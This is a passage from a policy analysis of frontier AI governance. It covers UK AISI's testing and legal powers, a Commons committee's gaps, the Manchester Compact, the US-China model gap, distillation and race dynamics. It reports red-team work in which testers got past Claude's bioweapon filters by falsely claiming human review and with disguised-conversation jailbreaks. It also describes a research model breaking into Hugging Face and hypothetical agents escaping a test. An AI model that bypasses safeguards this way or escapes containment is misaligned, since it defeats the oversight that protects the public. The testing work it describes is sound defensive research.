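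The last limit is the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in 2022 in a case about power plants. It requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Shutting down a model that hundreds of millions of people can use is arguably such a decision, and export law does not clearly mention it. The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act both specify which official may stop a model and under what conditions, so a shutdown order under either would have a much firmer basis than the letter Anthropic received in June.

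## Britain's testing institute and the case for giving it legal powers, 2023 to 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the best-known government laboratories for testing frontier models, but no law requires developers to let it test their models, and it cannot delay a release. On November 18, 2026, a House of Commons committee listed ten gaps in this arrangement and called for new laws to help fill them. Twelve days later Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out principles that overlap with the committee's and called for an international agreement on them, but his office announced no bill to give AISI legal powers.

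### What AISI does

AISI grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million, and it took its present form at the time of the Bletchley summit. A minister said in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that its job is to gather evidence about AI risks to inform government decisions.

Its staff test whether models can help with hacking or with chemical and biological weapons, and whether they might escape human control. In a hacking test, for example, they have a model attack a simulated company network and record how far it gets. They also try to bypass the safeguards meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, said the testers had bypassed the safeguards of every system they tried. However, one model's safeguards took about 40 times as much expert effort to bypass as those of another model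 released six months earlier.

In 2025 AISI advertised a yearly budget of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, nearly three times as many people as the EU's evaluation unit had when its powers took effect. The latest Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), which does not give AISI's share.

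Companies were slow to give AISI access. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not let AISI test their next models before release. By the end of that year, AISI and its American counterpart had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. According to Westminster Brief, a minister has since told Parliament that AISI is one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies. But "engaged" could mean anything from a meeting to weeks of testing, so this doesn't show that every company hands over every important model in time.

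The best-documented case of AISI's testing leading to a change in a safeguard comes from Anthropic, which described it in September 2025. Testers from AISI and CAISI attacked the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons, and found that they could get a request past them by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed it. They also built a jailbreak that disguised whole conversations, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to block that type of attack.

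This is Anthropic's own account, but the company has little reason to exaggerate how easily outsiders bypassed its filters. The case shows how much skilled testers can achieve when a company wants their help. If Anthropic had disagreed with the findings, AISI could have warned ministers, but it could not have required a fix.

The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. An MP later complained, in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), that the government had moved AISI's remit from safety to security when the two deserved equal weight. The complaint is fair about bias, but AISI kept working on loss of control, the subject of its directors' warning to Burnham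 in November 2026.

### The committee's ten gaps

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began its inquiry on October 13 by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

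The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls AISI's work "invaluable" but points out that AISI is not a regulator. Because cooperation is voluntary, AISI may not see a model before release or hear about an incident, and a company may not act when AISI's assessment of a model differs from its own. The ten gaps fall roughly into limits on what the government can know, decide and do.

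| | Gap in Britain | Closest existing law elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing | No legal power to get access to models | The European Commission can demand access |
| Knowing | No independent verification of safety claims | Illinois requires yearly audits from 2028 |
| Knowing | No mandatory incident reports | EU, California and, from 2027, New York and Illinois |
| Knowing | Too little protection for whistleblowers | California protects some employees |
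| Deciding | No definition of acceptable harm or risk | The EU and California leave thresholds to developers |
| Deciding | No safety evidence required before release | EU developers report by the day of release |
| Acting | Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | California requires summaries of risks from internal use |
| Acting | No power to restrict or halt a release | The EU can restrict or withdraw a model |
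| Acting | Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can undo | EU duties apply, but a recall can't retrieve published weights |
| Acting | Inadequate liability and redress | Chinese courts hold AI providers liable if they are at fault |

The committee wants to replace voluntary cooperation with legal duties, and the most obvious place to start is reporting. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Suppose AI agents made by Harrow, the invented company from earlier examples, escaped from a test and damaged a British water company's systems. The water company would have to report the attack, but Harrow would not, unless the bill covered it for another reason, such as running a data centre in Britain. The water company might know only that someone had broken in, while Harrow would know that its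 agents had escaped and might attack again.

Verification matters because companies control what outsiders can publish. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions may protect real secrets, but readers cannot check. A public body with the right to see the full text could at least say whether the redacted passages change the conclusion.

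The committee believes the government, answerable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. This would go further than the EU, which lets developers set their own thresholds. Britain already makes such decisions about nuclear power, where regulators limit the risk of death that a plant may create. AISI could supply much of the evidence for AI, but ministers would have to choose the limit and defend it. The committee also wants developers to produce evidence that a model is safe before they release it, so that officials don't have to prove afterwards that it was dangerous.

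To act on that evidence, the government would need the power to restrict or halt a release, with stronger safeguards when a release is irreversible. The committee also recommends controls on models that companies use only in-house, which would cover the kind of research model that broke into Hugging Face. It also calls for better ways for people harmed by AI to get redress.

The committee suggests combining targeted rules of this kind with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

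The duty to prevent harm has a good British precedent. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer must keep people safe so far as is reasonably practicable, and an employer accused of failing must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Unlike a compute threshold, a duty like this does not go out of date when training becomes cheaper. But from the duty alone, a company would know little in advance about how much testing is enough, so the regulator would still have to publish guidance.

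### From a promised law to the Manchester Compact

In July 2024, the new Labour government promised legislation on the developers of the most powerful models, but the bill never appeared. In November 2025, a minister told the Lords that he could not confirm its timing (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025)). By April 2026, the government held that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. Asked about AI legislation in July 2026, a minister pointed to AISI and to a bill on regulation for growth, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

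The Hugging Face break-in that month made the government's position harder to defend. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked whether ministers still thought voluntary commitments were enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told Byrne later in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

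The September call for a bill came from a different committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), deals largely with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reports that the committee wants a new oversight body "with teeth" covering the whole AI supply chain. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, reports that the committee's 20 recommendations would put duties on both developers and the organisations that use their systems, and would ban AI that infers people's emotions.

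The human rights committee's chair, Alex Sobel, also introduced his own bill to ban the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support it, but the government refused (Stan, 2026, in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government was still considering narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

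Others doubt that Britain needs a new regulator. Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, argued in a June debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026) that existing regulators should apply principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation. That could work well for AI in banks or hospitals, which already have regulators, but it does not help with an unreleased model that escapes from a test, because at that point nobody is using it for banking or medicine.

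Burnham gave the government's fullest answer on November 30, before the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other committees. AISI's directors had written to him the day before. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes passages in which they said that companies were using AI to build their next models and that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control it. They added that they "remain highly uncertain". *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that AISI also described current safety methods as having "significant limitations".

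Burnham also cited a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. He said the speed of the attack suggested that the hackers had used AI. Organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles:

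- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts check how developers manage those risks. Burnham suggested that they might work inside the laboratories.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain will take over the presidency. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The Prime Minister's Office promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill but did not announce a bill on frontier models.

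The second and third principles match the gaps the committee identified in incident reporting and verification. The first does not specify whether a government or only the developer could step in. None of the four mentions liability or who decides how much risk is acceptable. In September, Burnham said that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions on AI (Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). Until Britain has a law, however, companies still decide whether to release their models.

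The G20 is a sensible place to seek a deal because both the United States and China are members. But it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so the Compact could easily end up like the Bletchley Declaration, with broad support but no obligations. The Compact would be more useful if it set a deadline for reporting incidents and named an office in each country to receive the reports.

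### Would compulsion spoil voluntary access?

The best argument against giving AISI legal powers is that companies might then share less with it. A law can require a company to hand over a model and certain documents. It is much harder to require engineers to explain an early prototype, switch off safeguards so that testers can examine the model without them, or volunteer a worry that they can't yet prove. Companies may do these things for a research partner but deal with a regulator through lawyers. AISI might also lose staff who joined to do research and do not want to enforce rules.

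The EU's experience gives this argument some support. AISI helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026, while the EU's cybersecurity agency waited three months for access to Mythos 5, which shares the same underlying model. But the European Commission could not enforce its rules until August, so for most of that wait it had to rely on goodwill too. The comparison is therefore better evidence of AISI's expertise and relationships than of the effect of a law.

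Voluntary access is also least dependable when testing is most needed. A company has more reason to refuse access when it expects bad results or is racing a competitor to release, and a new developer may have no relationship with AISI. OpenAI and Microsoft have both called for mandatory testing in the United States, so some large developers no longer object to compulsion in principle.

Parliament could reduce the risk to cooperation by separating testing from punishment. Britain's air accident investigators can enter premises and demand evidence, but their purpose is to prevent accidents rather than assign blame, and a separate regulator enforces the safety rules. AISI could similarly have a right of access that it used only if a company refused a request, while another body handled fines and orders. Companies could continue to share more than the law required, and AISI would no longer have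 to worry that a company might respond to a critical finding by withholding its next model.

### What British law could do about foreign developers

A British law could apply to any company that sells access to its models in Britain, wherever it is based, as the EU's law does in Europe. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is therefore a little too pessimistic about such companies when it says that the firms developing most of the leading models are based in the United States and China and are beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices and many customers in Britain.

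Enforcement is harder against a company with nothing to lose in Britain. In October 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information under the Online Safety Act. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. A large AI developer would be less likely to defy a regulator this way, but it could withhold a model from Britain, which makes up only about 3% of the world economy. Britain could reduce the incentive to do so by asking for the same safety framework, model report and incident reports that developers already prepare for the EU.

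American law could still block AISI's access to models. The US Commerce Department's June ban on foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as worded, covered AISI's British testers. Under another such ban, a British legal demand for access would force the company to break either British or American law. The United States has also not disclosed whether foreign governments can test a model during US pre-release reviews. A British access law would therefore work much better alongside an agreement with the United States.

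AISI can test Chinese open-weight models without anyone's permission because they are free to download, and in 2026 it worked with CAISI on an assessment of one, Kimi K3. But Britain cannot make Chinese developers wait for test results before they release a model, and rules for British companies that build on them would not stop a criminal who runs a copy at home. For these models, AISI's main contribution is to warn hospitals, banks and government departments quickly about what attackers can now do.

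A shutdown order would also have limited reach. If ministers blocked Harrow 3 in Britain, hackers abroad could still use it to attack the Department for Work and Pensions. An international agreement would help most here, so a British power to stop models could reasonably wait for the G20. The case for waiting is much weaker for access and incident reporting, because British officials can use what they learn even if no other country joins in. Parliament could pass a short bill on those two duties while the G20 negotiates the rest.

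## Whether risk rules cost a country its lead

A common objection to rules on frontier models is that they will make a country lose its lead in AI. For American politicians, the rival is nearly always China. "Lead" can mean having the most capable models, the largest share of foreign customers or the widest use of AI at home. The United States leads in capability. Its share of foreign customers is less secure, and several European countries with stricter rules use AI more widely than it does.

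### Who holds which view

Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026) that risk rules make a country lose its lead. He argues that a government review before release would become a bottleneck that slows innovation and lets officials extract political concessions. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) adds that limits on releases could help Chinese companies win sales abroad. Supporters of this view, including Vice President Vance in his Paris speech, also cite compliance costs and rivals that American rules do not bind.

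Loesel's main example is China, where registration of AI services began as a light requirement and turned into licensing. But Chinese developers have stayed within months of American developers under that system, which weakens the claim that licensing ruins a country's AI industry. The system also subjects America's main rivals to a check before launch, though not before training.

On the other side, an essay in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States cannot regulate AI because China will not. People who share this view argue that trust speeds adoption, that compliance costs little compared with training, and that a serious incident would bring harsher rules. Events in 2026 support the last point. Members of Congress introduced a bill to shut down dangerous models two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Japan began drafting penalties it had earlier decided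 against.

A third group worries more about unpredictable intervention than about published rules. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reported this view among foreign officials and analysts in June 2026, after US export controls led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) asks for options between those two extremes.

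### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most independent estimates put the American lead over China at six to eight months. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. CAISI (2026) ran its own tests of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chris McGuire, a researcher interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, gives a similar figure. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University gives a much lower one in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-run newspaper China Daily. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) considers the future effect of new American restrictions.

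| Estimate | Gap |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own tests of the same model | About 2 months |
| McGuire, July 2026 | 6 to 8 months |
| Zhang, October 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Ahmed, November 2026, under the new restrictions | Up to 9 months |

Much of the disagreement over DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from the choice of tests. It scored 97% on one mathematics contest, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a software test that CAISI had kept private, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so its estimate deserves more weight than the developer's.

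Percentage gaps have the same problem. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a 2.7% difference between the best American and Chinese models. That could still mean a gap of many months, because scores bunch together when a test becomes easy for both. CAISI avoids this by rating models and tasks on a common scale of difficulty. On that scale, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

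The release of Kimi K3 by the Beijing company Moonshot AI in July 2026 led some analysts to abandon the usual estimate. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had caught up. But in the rankings the piece cites, K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the US government had held back both model families in June. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), calls the American lead "narrow and fragile".

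Safety rules have had no visible effect on the size of the American lead over China. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by SCSP, a think tank on technological competition, gives approximate values from Epoch AI's index. The American lead fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025, three months after the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply. The fall coincided with President Biden's reporting order, but that order could not delay a release, and a few points on a chart cannot isolate the effect of filing reports.

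### Chips and distillation matter more

American developers have far more computing power than Chinese ones. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centres for Epoch AI. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power its computers could use, then estimated which Huawei chips would fill the buildings. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they expect the Chinese site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

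At the chip speed assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy all of Horinger for about 36 days and all of Colossus 2 for less than three. A run ten times larger would take almost a year on Horinger and just under a month on Colossus 2.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a sixth each year, a 25-fold shortage equals about 22 months of progress. The measured gap is only about seven months, so Chinese developers must be making up much of the difference in other ways, including with foreign chips. McGuire cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

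Another way to catch up is distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and could reuse the o1 answers without paying for them again.

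Companies also do this on a far larger scale. According to SCSP, Anthropic says four Chinese companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. One of them, MiniMax, reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. These are an American competitor's allegations, and outsiders have not checked the counts.

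It is unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Distillation can copy selected skills cheaply, but it cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for powerful chips.

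To make distillation harder, the White House promised in April to help developers detect it and share information about it (Bloomberg Law, *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals*, 2026). At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments.

Foreign companies that rely on distillation cannot copy an American model's answers until they have access to the model, so a review that postpones its public release also postpones the copying. The developer loses some days of sales, but its lead over those companies may hardly change.

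### What a 30-day review delays

Suppose Harrow, the invented company from earlier examples, finishes training a model on August 1 and needs 20 days for its own tests. Government reviewers need 30 days and start on the same day. Harrow could have released the model on August 21, but now has to wait until August 31. A review of *d* days that overlaps *t* days of the developer's own testing adds:

added delay = d − t

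In this example, a 30-day review that overlaps with Harrow's own tests for 20 days adds 10 days. It would add nothing if it ran entirely alongside tests lasting 30 days or more, and the full 30 days if it started only after Harrow had finished testing.

The ten days postpone sales, but not necessarily the next training run. The reviewers need a copy of the finished model, while Harrow's researchers and most of its chips are free to start on the successor on August 2. The review would delay that successor if:

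- Harrow needed the revenue from the first model to pay for the next run
- the rules also barred Harrow from using the model in-house, where it would have written code or produced training data for its successor
- the review took up researchers or chips that the next run needed
- the reviewers found a flaw that Harrow could fix only by retraining the model

Delays to sales do not add up from one model to the next. If Harrow releases four models a year, each reaches customers ten days late while the company's research continues on schedule. If every review also held up the next training run by ten days, Harrow would lose 40 days a year. A seven-month lead would then disappear in a little over five years, provided its Chinese rivals had no delays.

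A review before release is therefore a weak threat to the capability lead, much weaker than an order to halt training or a ban on internal use. Developers use their own models for a growing share of their research, so a rule on internal use could slow the next model even if it did not limit training.

### What compliance costs

Few figures exist for what compliance costs frontier developers. Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated for the European Commission in 2021 that a quality management system would cost a company €193,000 to €330,000 to set up, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain. Their estimate covers high-risk uses of AI such as hiring software, so it leaves out most of what a frontier developer has to do, including having skilled testers attack its model.

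Compliance might cost a frontier developer $25 million a year, a deliberately high estimate that assumes 50 full-time specialists at $500,000 each. The FRONTIER Act's top tier starts at $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year, so compliance would take 0.75% of that budget for a company at the threshold. The same team would take 7.5% of the budget for a company at the middle tier's threshold of $1 billion over three years.

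The cost argument against risk rules is weak for the largest developers but reasonable for smaller ones, which is a good reason to give smaller companies fewer legal duties. Spending also understates the burden if the specialists who do the testing would otherwise have been improving the next model. But most developers already do much of this testing, so a law adds only the work they would not otherwise have done.

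### Foreign customers

Chinese models are doing well abroad, at least among developers who choose by price. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access many models, with about 85 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to China Daily. OpenRouter's figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and tokens are a poor guide to revenue because cheap models attract heavy use.

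Price is a simpler explanation for that popularity than American safety rules. CAISI compared the earlier DeepSeek V4 Pro with the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability and found DeepSeek cheaper on five of seven tests. Bresnick (2026) explains in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that Chinese companies can also serve foreign customers from data centres full of American chips.

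Unpredictable government intervention gives customers a different reason to leave. When the June letter led Anthropic to switch off its models, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warned against relying on a single supplier: "It is never a good idea to have one option." The research firm Gartner told companies to treat government action as an operational risk, and called the shutdown the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using. But Italy's privacy regulator had already made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for about four weeks in 2023.

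A published rule would do less harm to these customers. If a bank in Toronto knows that new American models may arrive ten days late, it can plan for the delay and keep using the old one. In June, the bank would have lost the model it was already using, on a Friday evening, without knowing whether access would return.

There is little evidence that customers have left. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models could be an attractive back-up for some uses, but that no other country is close enough in chips and data centres to make the administration reconsider. The EU launched its initiative to reduce dependence on foreign technology before the June letter, so the letter cannot have caused it. The White House says it is balancing innovation with security concerns that affect its allies too.

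### Europe's late arrivals

Europe's experience is the usual evidence that regulation keeps products away. Several well-known AI products did arrive late, or not at all.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, almost four months after the US and UK | Ireland's privacy regulator wanted more information about data protection |
| Anthropic's Claude app | Arrived in May 2024, ten months after the US and UK | Anthropic gave no detailed public reason |
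| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | Meta's 2024 licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | Meta cited unpredictable regulation, during a dispute over training on Europeans' posts |
| Apple Intelligence | Reached iPhones in spring 2025, about five months late | Apple cited the EU's competition rules for large platforms |

These cases show that regulation can deprive people of access to a product. But all four happened before the EU's duties for frontier models began in August 2025, and the known reasons concern privacy and competition, so they are weak evidence about the effects of requiring safety frameworks or incident reports. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in Europe with those duties in force, and withdrew it three days later because of an American order.

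### Use at home

A country can build the best models and still use them less than others do. Microsoft estimated that about 28% of working-age people in the United States used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with about 44% in France and Ireland and over 60% in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. It based these estimates on data from its own products, adjusted for how many people have other devices, so the exact figures are uncertain. The EU's rules were also only months old, but the French and Irish figures are still hard to reconcile with the claim that strict rules keep people from using AI.

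They do not prove that rules help, either. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems but 66% used AI regularly, so many people evidently use AI without trusting it. The claim that trust speeds adoption is more plausible for hospitals and banks, which are held responsible for mistakes and may want proof of testing before they buy.

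Cheap, adequate models may matter more for domestic use than the best ones. The Chinese government encourages distillation partly because small models are easier to install in factories across the country. Most factories and offices do not need the most capable models, so a review of those models would have little effect on this kind of use.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman use game theory to show why fear of losing can make everyone less safe. Each team in their model has a capability, *x*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *x − s* builds the first powerful AI, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

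A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers losing to be as bad as a disaster. If two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by Δ, the leader chooses:

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the rival must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. That is worth doing only if *s* − Δ is more than (1 − *e*) × *s*, which is what the rival gets from losing. The two are equal when *s* = Δ / *e*, the most safety the leader can choose without giving the rival a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 cuts the chance to 20%.

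Adding a legal minimum for safety to the example with a lead of 0.2 gives these results:

| Legal minimum | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 60% |
| 0.5, for the leader only | Rival | About 70% |
| 0.8, for the leader only | Rival | About 40% |
| 0.8, for both | Leader | Close to zero |

In this example, a rule that binds only the leader makes it lose the race. The mild rule also makes the outcome more dangerous, because the rival has to cut its precautions to about 0.3 to get ahead. Under the strict rule, the rival can win with more precautions than the leader would have taken without a rule. A common minimum is best for both safety and the leader's lead, because the rival can no longer overtake by being careless and the leader can be very safe without falling behind. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion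 about real policy, that the United States can slow down if it secures restraint from China in return.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that more teams and greater enmity between them can raise the danger. More surprisingly, knowing more about rivals' capabilities can raise it too, because a team that is slightly behind then knows exactly how much safety to give up to get ahead.

The race model makes strong assumptions: there is one finishing line, each team chooses its safety level once, and every precaution slows a team down. Real developers release new AI models every few months, and the company in second place still earns money. Some precautions, such as guarding model weights against theft, protect a lead. A review after training slows the next AI model only in the circumstances described above. The race model is therefore a better guide to a unilateral halt in training than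 to safety frameworks or incident reports.

### Foreign open-weight models

Open-weight models from abroad are the hardest case for domestic rules. If Harrow must add safeguards to a model that can hack, a foreign developer can still publish a similar model without them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can get round an open-weight model's safeguards by training it further.

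*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 trailed the best American models in two tests. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In the other test, those models took full control of the target in about 20 of 41 exercises, and K3 never did. But K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, so a well-protected company would be much harder to attack.

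Moonshot published K3's weights days after the test results appeared. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The index measures general capability, not hacking ability specifically. If hacking ability spread at the same pace, a dangerous capability that an American rule keeps behind safeguards in March could be available in a freely downloadable model in July.

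The American rule can still be useful. In four months, software companies can fix many of the flaws that a new model finds, and a less capable copy does less damage in the meantime. But the benefit depends on defenders using the time, and a rule that only postpones a release does not ensure that they do.

Banning American open-weight models would not solve the problem. An article in Just Security argues that foreign governments, universities and start-ups would turn to Chinese models instead, so the United States would lose customers without slowing China. An essay in Lawfare notes that more than 230 technology companies and organisations have warned against broad restrictions on open models. A piece in Tech Policy Press also opposes a ban, but argues that open models should still meet requirements to reduce risk. Such requirements are the better approach for domestic developers, who can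 test a model before they publish it. A country cannot impose them on foreign publishers unless those publishers want to sell there.

### Can export controls help?

McGuire proposes cutting Chinese developers off from American computing power. Distillation replaces only part of the training process, and developers still need large numbers of chips for the rest. K3 is also too large to run on an ordinary computer, so most customers have to use it through a data centre, usually one with American chips.

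The US government moved in this direction in November 2026, when it tightened restrictions on chip sales to China and issued a rule against Chinese companies using advanced chips remotely. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) discusses the remote-use rule. The rule closes a loophole, since a company that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent the same chip abroad.

Wessner's *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) concludes that export controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership without sustained investment at home. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning controls that miss their aims and impose serious costs. Washington may not enforce the controls strictly, because it also wants deals with Beijing. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* predicts a compromise between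 bargaining and strict enforcement.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can reduce these risks only at the right chokepoints. Training is a better chokepoint than use, since training takes tens of thousands of chips for months and running a single copy takes very few. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes if compressed to four bits each. About 20 H100 chips could hold that and still have enough memory left to run the model, and renting them would cost about $50 an hour at the price used earlier. Export controls could delay K3's successor by months, but a criminal group could easily afford to rent the chips needed to run K3.
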